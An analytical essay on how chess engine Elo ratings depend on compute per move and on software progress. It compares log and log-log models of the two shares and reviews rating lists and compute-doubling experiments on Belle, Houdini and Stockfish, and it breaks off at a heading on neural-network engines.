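# Chess ratings as a function of compute and time: why the shares of hardware and software change

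## Elo ratings, chess engines and computing power

A chess engine is a computer program that plays chess. Engines have grown stronger for decades because computers became faster and programmers wrote better programs. Chess is convenient for studying how much each contributed because players share a numerical scale of strength, and testers have published engine ratings on that scale since 1984.

### The Elo scale

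Arpad Elo designed the rating system that carries his name for the United States Chess Federation, and FIDE, the world federation, took it up at the beginning of the 1970s. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces it to a single rule: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given expected share of the points, where a win earns one point and a draw half a point. The usual formula is

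expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players have d = 0 and expect half the points. For d = 100, the power of ten comes to about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so a player 100 points above an opponent expects about 64% of the points. At 200 points the figure is just under 76%.

A rearrangement of the formula matters for everything that follows. Write p for the expected score. The odds are then p/(1−p), the number of points a player expects for each point that goes to the opponent, and

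p/(1−p) = 10^(d/400), or d = 400 · log10(p/(1−p)).

Elo is a log-odds scale, so adding points to a rating multiplies the player's odds. An extra 100 points multiplies them by about 1.78 and an extra 400 by ten, whether the player started at 1500 or 3500. The expected score rises more slowly as a player's lead grows. The first 100 points of advantage lift it from 50% to 64%, while going from 400 to 500 points ahead lifts it only from 91% to 95%.

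A federation updates a player's rating by adding up the player's expected scores over a set of games, comparing the sum with the actual score, and moving the rating up or down in proportion to the difference. Real results depart slightly from the curve. Regan notes that human players with a 200-point advantage in fact score under 75%, which he attributes to uncertainty in the ratings.

The scale has no natural zero because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. If a federation added 500 points to every rating, every prediction would stay the same. A rating therefore has meaning only in comparison with others on the same scale. On the FIDE scale, players call someone rated 2200 or above a "master", and the grandmaster title requires 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014, above Garry Kasparov's peak of 2851.

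### How an engine chooses a move

An engine finds its move by combining evaluation with search. Evaluation turns a position into one number, usually in hundredths of a pawn. In the classical scheme that Regan describes, a knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350 of these units, a rook about 500 and a queen somewhere between 850 and 1,000. The program then adjusts the total for such things as mobility, pawn structure and the safety of the king. (Stockfish, the best-known engine of recent years, has used a neural network in its evaluation since version 12.)

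A static number of this kind doesn't account for what is about to happen on the board, such as a capture on the next move, so the engine searches ahead. It tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, building a tree of positions down to some depth. It evaluates the positions at the bottom and passes the values back up, taking the highest value where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. It then plays the move with the highest value. This procedure is called minimax. Each position the engine visits is a node, and the work a search takes is usually measured in nodes.

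The tree grows quickly because a typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35, looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) produces about 1.5 million final positions. Designing a good search is mostly a matter of skipping positions that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose the engine has found a move worth 3 and is examining an alternative. If the opponent's first reply limits the alternative to at most 2, the engine can drop it without examining any other reply. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. At best, it cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root, in this case from 1.5 million to about 1,200. Regan estimates that the number of positions then grows about sixfold per ply.

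Engines also store the positions they have already searched, so they avoid repeating work when different move orders lead to the same position. Late move reductions save time by searching less promising moves to a shallower depth, but the engine can then miss the right move if it looks poor at low depth.

Nearly all engines search to depth one, then depth two, and so on until their time runs out, so they can use any extra computation. But each additional ply multiplies the number of nodes to search. If that factor is six, doubling the nodes searched adds only about two fifths of a ply.

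### Speed, time and compute per move

The number of nodes that an engine can search before it must move depends on how fast the machine runs and on how long the engine may think:

nodes per move = nodes per second × seconds per move.

From here on, "compute per move" means this product, so speed and time are interchangeable. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives an example with Stockfish 8, which searched about 777,000 nodes a second on a 2.4 GHz AMD Athlon processor. Forty moves in 15 minutes leaves 22.5 seconds a move, enough to search 17.5 million nodes. A machine ten times as fast searches that many in 2.25 seconds, so it can reproduce the Athlon's play with 90 seconds for the forty moves. An experimenter can therefore find out, to a good approximation, how a modern engine would have played on an old computer by running it on a new one with less time.

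The approximation is limited because machines differ in memory as well as speed, and old processors lack instructions that modern programs rely on. Stockfish 8, for example, had to be recompiled to run on the oldest ones. Regan points out that splitting a search across several processor cores also yields less than the full benefit of the extra cores. The amount of calculation per node varies between engines too, because a program with a more elaborate evaluation spends longer on each position, so node counts are safest for comparing an engine with itself.

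Stockfish 8 searches about 1,000 nodes a second on a 386 processor from 1989, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999, and 71 million on an AMD 5950X from 2021. By this measure, home computers became roughly 70,000 times faster in 32 years, doubling in speed about every two years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* warns that the speeds matched to each year may be off by a factor of a few. Over such a long span, even an error of a factor of four in either direction would only put the doubling time between 1.8 and 2.3 years.

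### One engine, two kinds of progress

Hardware progress is the rating that an unchanged program gains when it moves to a faster machine. Software progress is the rating that a new program gains over an old one on the same machine. Jon Dart's engine Arasan provides an example of each, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, its Swedish initials) tested it on two computers. The older computer has a four-core Intel Q6600 processor at 2.4 GHz, and the newer one has an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X at 3.6 GHz.

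*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) lists Arasan 23.4 at 3439 on the Q6600 and 3524 on the Ryzen. Because the program was the same, the 85-point difference is due to hardware progress. On the Q6600, Arasan 23.4 was also rated 202 points higher than version 21.2, a gain due to software progress. These differences correspond to expected scores of 62% for the better computer against the worse one and 76% for the newer version against the older one.

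The step between the processors and the step between the versions may cover different years, so these two numbers should not be read as shares of anything. The ratings were also provisional, one based on 160 games and the other on 361. "Hardware" here covers a bit more than speed, because the newer computer has eight times the memory.

### Two rating lists

Figures like these come from rating lists. Groups of testers compile these lists by playing engines against one another, typically in many thousands of games, and computing Elo ratings from the results. The testers behind the two lists that matter most here handle hardware in opposite ways.

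The SSDF list is the older of the two lists. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* dates the association's forerunner to 1979, and the yearly series of top ratings begins in 1984. SSDF plays long games, with two hours for the first 40 moves and then an hour for every 20 moves, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020). It rates each program on computers from the same period as the program. The hardware log in *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) runs from a 90 MHz Intel Pentium through a 200 MHz Pentium, a 450 MHz AMD K6-2 and a 1.2 GHz Athlon to the Q6600 and the Ryzen. Each rating therefore applies to a program running on a particular computer, and the top rating has risen because both programs and computers have improved.

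"Of its day" is a little imprecise, because the association uses the same machines for years before changing them. The Ryzen was its latest platform in December 2020 and still was in May 2023.

The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) date from 2005, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. The testers are volunteers whose computers differ in speed, so they adjust the time limits to compensate. CCRL's page of testing conditions sets the standard at the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K at 3.5 GHz. Each tester runs Stockfish 10 as a speed test to find the equivalent time on their own computer. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) still uses the i7-4770K as the reference.

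An earlier version of the rules set the standard at 40 minutes on an Athlon that completed a test with the engine Crafty in 48 seconds. For example, the owner of a slower computer that took 55 seconds gave the engines 40 × 55/48 minutes, or 46 after rounding. Kirill Kryukov, who wrote the scripts behind the lists, explained that this adjustment lets single-processor engines search a comparable number of nodes on different computers.

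So when a new single-processor engine outranks an old one on CCRL, most of the difference comes from software. The comparison is limited to single-processor engines because CCRL does not adjust for the advantage of using several processors at once. It lists multiprocessor entries separately, with the number of processors beside the name.

In 2008, the top SSDF rating jumped by about four years' worth of ordinary progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump to both hardware and software, based on an analysis by Katja Grace. SSDF had moved some programs from the 1.2 GHz Athlon to the Q6600 just as a strong new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. CCRL and a similar list, CEGT, had not changed their hardware, and they recorded large but smaller jumps for the new engine. The difference roughly matched the 120 points that the average program on the SSDF list gained at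 the time, so those 120 points probably came from the new computer and the rest of the jump from Rybka.

### The record since 1984

The SSDF series starts with the Novag Super Constellation, a dedicated chess computer with a 4 MHz 6502 processor. It led the list in 1984 with a rating of 1631, well below master strength.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with specialised chess hardware, beat Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. Six games are too few to fix an Elo rating for Deep Blue, though accounts of the period often give one. The score corresponds to a performance about 58 points above Kasparov's rating, but if one of Deep Blue's wins had been a loss, the result would have been about 58 points below it. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts Deep Blue at 2900 and calls the choice a bit arbitrary. By the same account, ordinary home computers passed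 human level around 2005, with Shredder 9 running on SSDF's 1.2 GHz Athlon.

In May 2023 the neural-network engine Lc0 0.29.0 became the first program above 3600 on the SSDF list, with 3610 after 297 games.

Stockfish has led most of the recent tables, though rivals are close. An unofficial mirror of CCRL's (2026) blitz list for standard chess shows Stockfish 17.1 on eight processors in first place on 16 May, at 3792. Banks reports that by 5 September, Stockfish 18 led CCRL's list for Chess324, a variant with shuffled starting positions, at 3829. On the list for Fischer random chess, another such variant, Reckless was first at 4101 and Stockfish 18 second at 4093. Testing of Stockfish 19 was just beginning.

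Stockfish 18 thus had two ratings 264 points apart on the same day. Each list has its own zero point, so the gap does not measure progress. Rating differences between engines can be compared across lists, though imperfectly. Stockfish 18 was rated 95 points above the engine Dragon 3.3 on both lists, but some other pairs of engines were much further apart on one list than on the other.

Even within the SSDF list, the zero point of the rating scale has changed. Chess Programming Wiki records a series of downward corrections between 1985 and 2000 that brought computer ratings into line with human ratings. The corrections totalled around 280 points, including about 70 in 1989 and 100 in 2000. A graph that joined uncorrected figures from before 2000 to later ones would show a drop caused by the corrections rather than by weaker engines.

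The series runs from 1631 to 3610, a gap of 1,979 points. With that gap, the formula gives the weaker machine about one point in 89,000 games, so nobody could check it by playing the two machines against each other. Testers instead connect them through long chains of opponents closer in strength, and CCRL advises against pairing engines more than about 400 points apart.

Taken at face value, those 1,979 points over 39 years come to about 51 a year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found nearly the same rate, around fifty points a year over four decades. AI Impacts plotted the best SSDF rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, treated the trend as linear, and found no jump as large as ten years' progress. The SSDF line looks roughly straight apart from the bump in 2008.

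## Elo as a compute term plus a time term

That nearly straight line doesn't show how much of the rise came from faster computers and how much from better programs. Charlie Steiner suggested a formula for their combined effect in a short December 2021 comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay on forecasts that compare computers with brains and evolution. Steiner wrote that, judging by eye, Elo looks like log(log(compute)) + time.

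Steiner was eyeballing a graph from an experimenter called Hippke, who had run Stockfish 8 with less and less compute. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had just brought the graph into a dispute about how much AI progress owes to hardware. Christiano remarked that hardware looked more important for reaching the playing strength of 1995, and software for reaching that of 2015. Steiner's formula gives a reason why the answer changes with the year. He treated it as a sketch, ignoring every constant and openly wondering whether he should be guessing about chess at all. The reasoning still holds up well enough to be worth redoing with the constants included.

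### What the two terms stand for

Let C be an engine's compute per move and t the time in years. Then write

Elo = f(C) + b·t

In the formula Elo = f(C) + b·t, the compute term f(C) is the rating as a function of compute with the program held fixed. The time term b·t is the rating that better programs add over t years with compute held fixed, at b points a year. The formula needs no starting constant because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding the two terms assumes that a better program gains the same number of points on a slow computer as on a fast one.

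Compute grows too. If it grows exponentially, its natural logarithm, ln(C), rises by a constant amount g every year. For computers that double in speed every two years, g is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35.

Differentiating with respect to time gives the yearly gain in rating:

dElo/dt = (rating gained per unit of ln(C)) × g + b

A unit of ln(C) is a multiplication of compute by about 2.72, which is an awkward step to think in. Doublings are easier, and the product comes out the same:

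points per year = Elo per doubling × doublings per year + software's points per year

Elo per doubling is the rating an unchanged engine gains when its compute per move doubles. Suppose it is 60, compute doubles every two years, and software adds 20 points a year. Hardware then contributes 60 × ½ = 30 of the 50 points gained each year, or 60%. That share can change if Elo per doubling, the rate of doubling, or the yearly software gain changes. The log model and the log-log model differ only in how they treat Elo per doubling.

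### The log model

In the log model every doubling of compute is worth the same, so the compute term is a·ln(C) for some constant a. Let c be the value of ln(C) at t = 0. Then

Elo = a·ln(C) + b·t

ln(C) = c + g·t

Elo = a·c + (a·g + b)·t

dElo/dt = a·g + b

Compute's share of the yearly gain is a·g/(a·g + b). There is no t in that expression, so the share never changes.

Each extra node adds less Elo as the total grows, so an extra million nodes helps an engine that already searches a billion less than one that searches a thousand. But compute grows exponentially over time, so its logarithm grows linearly. Adding a linear time term to the logarithm of compute therefore gives a straight line in which hardware and software have fixed shares, and does not by itself produce a shift from hardware to software.

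Researchers do use the log model. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts rating gaps between versions of Stockfish into gains in efficiency with the factor exp(ΔElo/142.987), where ΔElo is the gap. The constant works out at 99 points per doubling, whichever versions and whatever computer one has in mind. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted the same shape to 31 historical chess programs and got

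Elo = 1,078 + 242·log10(compute)

or about 73 points per doubling, with no time term at all.

Elo is a log-odds scale, so if a player's rating rises with the logarithm of compute, their odds against a fixed opponent rise as a power of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for games in general. With the slope of 242, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about four.

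### The log-log model

Steiner took a second logarithm. He also set a, b and g to 1 and c to 0, so that ln(C) is simply t:

Elo = ln(ln(C)) + t

Elo = ln(t) + t

dElo/dt = 1/t + 1

Compute contributes 1/t of the yearly Elo gain of 1/t + 1, and software contributes the remaining 1. Compute's share is therefore (1/t)/(1/t + 1) = 1/(1 + t), which starts near 100% and falls towards zero as t grows. Software's yearly contribution overtakes compute's at t = 1.

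| t | Compute (e^t) | Gain from compute | Gain from software | Compute's share, log-log model | Compute's share, log model with a = b = g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.25 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | 8,103 | 0.11 | 1 | 10% | 50% |

In this table, one unit of t is the time compute takes to grow 2.72-fold, which is about 2.9 years if compute doubles every two years.

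Putting the constants back changes the numbers but not the pattern:

Elo = a·ln(ln(C)) + b·t

ln(C) = c + g·t

dElo/dt = a·g/(c + g·t) + b

Since c + g·t is just ln(C), hardware contributes a·g/ln(C) points a year. It falls level with software's b when

ln(C) = a·g/b

and on the calendar that happens at t = a/b − c/g.

An engine gains a fixed number of points each time its compute doubles in the log model, and each time its compute is squared in the log-log model. In the log-log model, the thousandfold increase from a thousand nodes a move to a million therefore adds as many points as the millionfold increase from a million to a trillion. Elo per doubling is roughly 0.69·a/ln(C), so it halves over each of those steps. With a = 2,000, a number chosen only for illustration, a doubling adds 191 points at a thousand nodes, 98 at a million and 50 at a trillion.

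The crossover formula is very sensitive to its inputs. If a is still 2,000, compute doubles every two years and software adds 50 points a year, the crossover comes at about a million nodes a move. If software adds only 25 points a year, ln(C) at the crossover doubles, which squares the compute and moves the crossover to about a trillion nodes a move. The two crossovers are forty years apart. An error of a factor of two in the pace of software is plausible in this field, and it can move the crossover by more years than the whole Swedish rating series covers.

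Fogelson and colleagues' paper compares two projects whose compute grows exponentially at different rates and works out what happens to the performance gap between them. If performance follows log(compute), the gap widens forever. If it follows log(log(compute)), the gap settles at a constant, which is a·ln(2) points for two copies of an engine when compute doubles every year for one and every two years for the other. For well-behaved curves any flatter than this, the gap closes. Although the log-log curve flattens, it has no ceiling, whereas chess presumably does because no engine can beat perfect play. The paper cites experiments by Andy Jones in which Elo eventually levelled off as programs spent more compute on each move. Near such a ceiling, the log-log model would overstate hardware's contribution, and a time term that rises by b points every year forever would also be wrong.

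### The unit of compute

The log-log formula has an awkward property that the log model lacks: the answer depends on the unit in which one counts compute.

Measuring compute in thousands of nodes instead of nodes divides C by 1,000. In the log model, this subtracts the constant a·ln(1,000) from every rating, which is harmless. With a second logarithm, the subtraction happens inside the outer logarithm and changes the shape of the curve. For example, Stockfish 8 on the 2.4 GHz Athlon could search 17.5 million nodes in a tournament move, so ln(C) is 16.7 in nodes, 9.8 in thousands of nodes and 2.9 in millions of nodes. Elo per doubling is roughly proportional to a/ln(C), so the same a implies almost six times as much Elo per doubling when C is in millions of nodes as when it is in nodes. In billions of nodes, ln(C) is negative, so the outer logarithm is undefined.

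The crossover at t = 1 has the same problem. Taken literally, it occurs when ln(C) = 1, at 2.7 units of compute. If the unit is a node, the engine looks at fewer than three positions before it moves. Steiner had said he was ignoring constants, so this is no objection to his point, but without them the formula can't be used to work out a date or a compute level.

The fix is to choose a reference level C₀ and write the compute term as a·ln(ln(C/C₀)). The constant c is then the logarithm of the ratio of starting compute to C₀. No theory of chess gives a value for C₀, so it has to be fitted, using the rate at which the Elo gain per doubling of compute falls.

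The Elo gained per doubling of compute is approximately inversely proportional to ln(C/C₀). Suppose a doubling adds 100 points at one level of compute and 50 points at a level a thousand times higher. The logarithm must have doubled between the two levels. Since it rose by ln(1,000), or 6.9, it started at 6.9, and C₀ is a thousandth of the lower level. If the second measurement were 80 points instead of 50, the logarithm would have grown by only a quarter, so it would have started at 27.6, and C₀ would be a trillionth of the lower level. If software adds 25 points a year and compute doubles every two years, hardware's contribution falls to match software's when a doubling adds 50 points. Reaching that point from the lower level takes a thousandfold increase in compute in the first case and a trillionfold increase in the second.

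The unit problem matters when someone extends the curve past the data. It doesn't affect the shares at a level of compute where Elo per doubling has been measured directly, because Elo per doubling times doublings per year gives points per year whatever the unit of compute, and the calculation doesn't need C₀.

### What can move the shares

Hardware's share depends on the Elo gained per doubling of compute, the number of doublings per year, and the Elo points software adds per year.

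- The compute term can flatten, so that each doubling buys less than the last. The double logarithm is one shape that does this and a curve with a plateau is another.
- Compute can grow faster or more slowly. In the earlier example, with 60 points per doubling and 20 points a year from software, hardware's share drops from 60% to 43% if the doubling time stretches from two years to four. This works in the log model too. Thompson, Ge and Manso found that the cost of the machines used for chess peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since, so after that date rising budgets no longer added to the growth of compute.
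- Software can speed up or slow down. The efficiency series in *Estimating Idea Production* has a visible jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers brought in its neural network.

A flattening compute term comes with a condition that is easy to miss. It shifts the shares only if better programs add rating directly, as the plus sign in the model assumes. Suppose a better program instead behaves like a faster computer and multiplies compute by a factor A, with ln(A) rising by m a year. Put that inside the double logarithm:

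Elo = a·ln(ln(C) + ln(A))

dElo/dt = a·(g + m)/(ln(C) + ln(A))

Hardware's share is now g/(g + m), and it stays fixed however much the curve flattens, because hardware and software face the same diminishing returns. In the log model, multiplying compute by a software factor is equivalent to adding a separate software term, since a·ln(A·C) = a·ln(A) + a·ln(C). With a second logarithm the two are no longer equivalent, and only the separate term produces a crossover.

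Experiments can help decide between the two assumptions by measuring the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older program's compute must rise for it to play as well as a newer one. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. This factor should be the same at every level of compute if better programs multiply compute, but should grow with compute if they add rating on top of a log-log compute term. In the second case, with compute counted in nodes, a factor of 32 at a million nodes a move would become about 180 at a billion. Hippke strongly assumed that his result would also hold for longer games, where the predictions differ, but he tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so the question remains open.

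In the thread under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano said that you basically cannot scale old algorithms up to modern performance. If that is right, a modest constant multiplier is a poor description over long spans. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested this might be because each algorithm has a range of compute over which more of it helps, with steep diminishing returns beyond, and a large part of what new algorithms do is extend that range. Xu offered this as his own mental model and said he had no idea whether one of his examples was true.

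Xu's suggestion is a version of adaptation, meaning software improvement that pays off only, or mainly, on larger computers. The additive model has no room for it. Earlier in 2021 Christiano had put the issue as a question, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, and offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. The simplest way to let adaptation into the log model is with a product term:

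Elo = a·ln(C) + b·t + k·t·ln(C)

With the product term, a year of software work is worth b + k·ln(C) points, so it adds more on a big computer than on a small one. Likewise, a doubling of compute adds more points to a new program than to an old one. The points from the product term come from hardware and software together, so how they are credited depends on the order of the upgrades. If the computer is upgraded first, the extra points are credited to software, while the reverse order credits them to hardware.

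### Why a straight line does not settle it

If compute grows exponentially, the log model predicts that ratings will rise linearly over time, and the record looks linear. In January 2018, Ed Felten charted computer chess ratings since the 1980s on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He called the result "remarkably linear", although computing capacity and algorithms had both improved exponentially. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses similar words for a longer series, Luke Muehlhauser's compilation of the strongest engines' ratings from 1963 to 2011. Those ratings climbed from around 1500 for an early version of MacHack to an estimated 3200 for Deep Rybka 3.

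When Elo rises in a straight line, the combined rate of improvement from hardware and software is constant, but the rate from each can change. Hardware can contribute less over time while software contributes more. Felten argued that exponential inputs can give merely linear output, not that hardware and software each contributed at a steady rate.

Here are three invented histories. Like the Swedish series, each covers 39 years and a gain of about 1,980 points. Compute starts at 1,000 nodes a move and doubles every two years. Where the compute term is log-log, a is 1,000 and compute is measured in nodes.

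| Invented history | Hardware, points a year | Software, points a year | Total, points a year | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log compute term, steady software | 28 | 23 | 51 | 55% |
| Log-log compute term, steady software | 50, falling to 17 | 23 | 73, falling to 40 | 69%, falling to 42% |
| Log-log compute term, accelerating software | 50, falling to 17 | 1, rising to 34 | 51 | 98%, falling to 33% |

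The log history and the accelerating history produce exactly the same straight line of rating against time. Hardware's share of the rating gain stays constant in one and falls from nearly all to a third in the other, so no chart of rating against time can be used to distinguish them, however good the data.

With a log-log compute term and steady software progress, the modeled rating history bends as the yearly gain falls from 73 points to 40, but it never rises more than about 145 points above a straight line between its two ends. A bend that small would be hard to see in the actual record, because downward corrections to the Swedish scale before 2001 came to around 280 points and the jump of 2008 added some 200 points, equal to about four years of progress. I therefore think the straightness of the record is only mild evidence against the log-log model with steady software, if the constants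 are anything like these.

In a follow-up post, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten reported an objection from readers that linear improvement in Elo should count as exponential improvement in quality. The objection has some merit. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a straight line in Elo becomes an exponential in odds. But hardware's and software's shares of progress at any given moment stay the same, because converting Elo to another measure of strength multiplies both yearly contributions by the same factor, which cancels when either is divided by the total. The choice of scale affects only the shares over a long period, because some scales give more weight to the early years and others to the later ones.

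Plotting rating against compute instead of time does not get around the problem, since compute and time rise together. Suppose the log model is exactly true, with both its terms. Time can then be written as t = (ln(C) − c)/g, and substituting that gives

Elo = (a + b/g)·ln(C) + a constant

Fitting rating to compute alone gives a straight line with slope a + b/g. This slope includes all of software's contribution, so the fit attributes that contribution to hardware.

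In Thompson, Ge and Manso's fit, compute explains 88% of the variation in rating across 31 programs. They describe the other 12% as residual variation, for example from algorithmic improvement independent of computing power. But if software improved steadily while compute grew, most of its effect would be counted in the 88%. To guard against spurious correlation between two rising trends, they also compared changes in rating with changes in compute. The slope fell from 242 points per tenfold increase in compute to 93, with a standard error of 55, and changes in compute explained only 3% of the variation in rating changes.

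The same dataset is compatible with hardware shares as far apart as 38% and 100%, depending on which slope is true. Compute in the data grew by 0.14 in log10 a year, or 38%. If the true slope is 242, hardware supplied the whole gain of about 34 points a year. If it is 93, hardware supplied 13 points and software the other 21, so hardware's share is 38%. The lower slope may well be too low. Thompson, Ge and Manso note that comparing changes is a demanding test, because programmers need time to adapt to new hardware, and in their wider conclusion they credit computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to harness it.

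Carl Shulman, discussing compute and labour in the thread where Steiner posted his formula, wrote that if two inputs rise in perfect step, their history cannot show which had the larger marginal effect. He suggested looking at evidence that breaks the correlation, including experiments with old and new software on old and new hardware. Such experiments are easy to run in chess. An experimenter can measure the compute term by holding the program fixed and varying its compute, and the time term by holding the compute fixed and varying the program.

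## How much rating each doubling of compute buys

To measure the compute term, an experimenter has two copies of the same engine play many games against each other, gives one copy twice the compute of the other, and converts the score into an Elo difference. Repeating the match at successively higher levels of compute gives the Elo gain for each doubling. The log model predicts that this gain stays the same, while the log-log model predicts that it shrinks.

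### Newborn's rule and Thompson's Belle

Monty Newborn suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force chess program raises its rating by 100 points. If the search tree grows 5.5-fold with each ply, searching one ply deeper takes about two and a half doublings, which by his rule adds about 250 points.

Ken Thompson tested this in the late 1970s on his chess machine Belle. He had one copy search a fixed number of plies and play twenty games against a copy that searched one ply deeper, repeating the match at each depth from three plies to eight. The three-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy, which scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply copy. By those scores, the extra ply added 241 Elo in the first match and 168 in the second. Soon afterwards he ran a larger experiment, with twenty games for every pairing of depths from four plies to nine. The gains agreed with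 Newborn's rule at around four to six plies and were smaller beyond that. Thompson's rating curve flattened above about 2000, while one in Newborn's book looked almost straight as far as 2500.

With only twenty games, the standard error on one match can approach 100 points, so no single match can distinguish a ply worth 250 points from one worth 150. Thompson was unsure where the curve began to flatten. In a 2005 oral history, he recalled a rough calculation that 12 or 13 plies would make a machine a contender for the world title. Belle searched 8 plies at the time and played at perhaps 2300. At 250 points a ply, it would have reached 3300 with 12 plies, far above any human, so his estimate implied that later plies would be worth much less. The team that built Deep Blue also expected smaller gains than Newborn's rule predicts. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing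 Power*, they planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling.

The writer gwern, who posted the passages about Belle in the comments on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, was suspicious of the claim that the gains flattened. Thompson seemed never to have returned to the question after the 1980s, and gwern suspected that practitioners had mistaken a logarithm or a power law for a curve going flat, and had concluded that more compute was futile. Gwern thought Belle might well have kept improving with more compute, as programs did in Andy Jones's study of the board game Hex, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). That paper suggests that each Hex player in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins. A player with twice the compute would then have the best strategy twice as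 often as its opponent, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 120 Elo, for every doubling at every level.

Thompson's horizontal axis was search depth in plies, and each extra ply multiplies the nodes by a roughly constant factor. The axis was therefore already logarithmic in nodes, and a logarithmic relationship would have appeared as a straight line, so the suspicion doesn't quite fit his experiment. But twenty games a match were too few to show much about the shape of the bend, and gwern was right to want better data.

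### Two modern ladders

The most careful measurements of successive doublings come from Laskos's computer-chess forum post, *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. Laskos played two copies of Houdini 3, an engine from about 2013, against each other, with one searching twice as many nodes per move. The first six matches ran to 5,000 games each, the next three to about 2,000 each and the last three to about 1,000 each. The rating gain measured for each doubling has a standard error of 4 to 7 points.

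Hippke's ladder for Stockfish 8 started from the engine's CCRL rating of 3302 at 17.5 million nodes a move. Hippke then repeatedly halved the thinking time. The first match played Stockfish with 90 seconds for 40 moves against Stockfish with 45. The early matches had 100 games each, and those in the second half of the ladder had 1,000.

| Doubling that starts from (nodes a move) | Houdini 3 gains | Stockfish 8 gains |
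|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 303 | |
| 4,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 8,000 | 237 | 201 |
| 16,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 32,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 64,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 128,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 256,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 512,000 | 115 | 108 |
| 1 million | 93 | 35 |
| 2 million | 79 | 28 |
| 4 million | 78 | 20 |
| 8 million | | 14 |

(Stockfish's node counts are about 7% higher than the ones in the first column.)

Houdini gains less from each successive doubling of compute, and the twelve doublings together add 1,998 points. The gain falls to Newborn's figure of 100 points per doubling at around a million nodes per move.

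Stockfish 8's rating falls further and much less smoothly. A step of 86 points sits between steps of 277 and 175, which is more scatter than 1,000 games should leave. The very short time per move may be the cause. On the example machine in Hippke's post, which searches 7.8 million nodes a second, the engine has about half a millisecond a move at the bottom step, so ordinary delays inside the computer would start to matter. At the top, the results are uncertain because there are too few games. Even if three quarters of 100 games end in draws, the standard error is about 17 points, so a measured gain of 14 is compatible with no gain and with a gain of 45.

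Above a million nodes the two engines differ by a factor of three. Three doublings add 250 points to Houdini and 83 to Stockfish 8. Other tests of Stockfish land on both sides of Hippke's figures:

- *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, reports doubled thinking time for Stockfish 9. The gain was 109 points starting from 40 moves in 15 seconds, 83 from one minute, 46 from five minutes and 45 from twenty minutes, the last over only 100 games. At a million nodes a second, twenty minutes for 40 moves means 30 million nodes a move.
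- Meloni, in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, ran Stockfish 13 with and without its neural network. At 64 million nodes a move the network was worth about 100 points, and the version with it needed only a sixteenth of the nodes to draw level. Four doublings were therefore worth about 100 points, or 25 each.
- Blass, in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, cites a match between 102 million nodes a move and 51 million. It ended with 11 wins, 3 losses and 86 draws, a gain of 28 points.

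Each doubling of compute adds somewhere between 14 and 50 points to Stockfish's rating at tens of millions of nodes, and it is hard to be more precise than that. Part of the spread probably comes from the openings. The sample command in Hippke's post loads no set of opening positions, and strong engines starting from the ordinary position draw most of their games, which reduces the measured difference.

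The Stockfish developers' own tests show the same decline at shorter times. In games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, each extra 1% of speed added 2.10 points to the engine's rating, equivalent to 146 points per doubling. In games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, it added 1.43 points, equivalent to 99 per doubling. When the developers gave one side eight times as much time in the 60-second games, it gained 218 points, or about 73 per doubling over three doublings. The slope from the 60-second games also accounts for the 99 points per doubling implied by the conversion factor in *Estimating Idea Production*. The 10-second games would have given a figure almost 50% higher.

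In Blass's data, doubling from 100 to 200 nodes a move gained Stockfish only 40 points, while doubling from 3,125 to 6,250 gained it 286. The gain per doubling rises at first, so any simple formula for the compute term has to start at some minimum number of nodes.

### Engines that lean on a neural network

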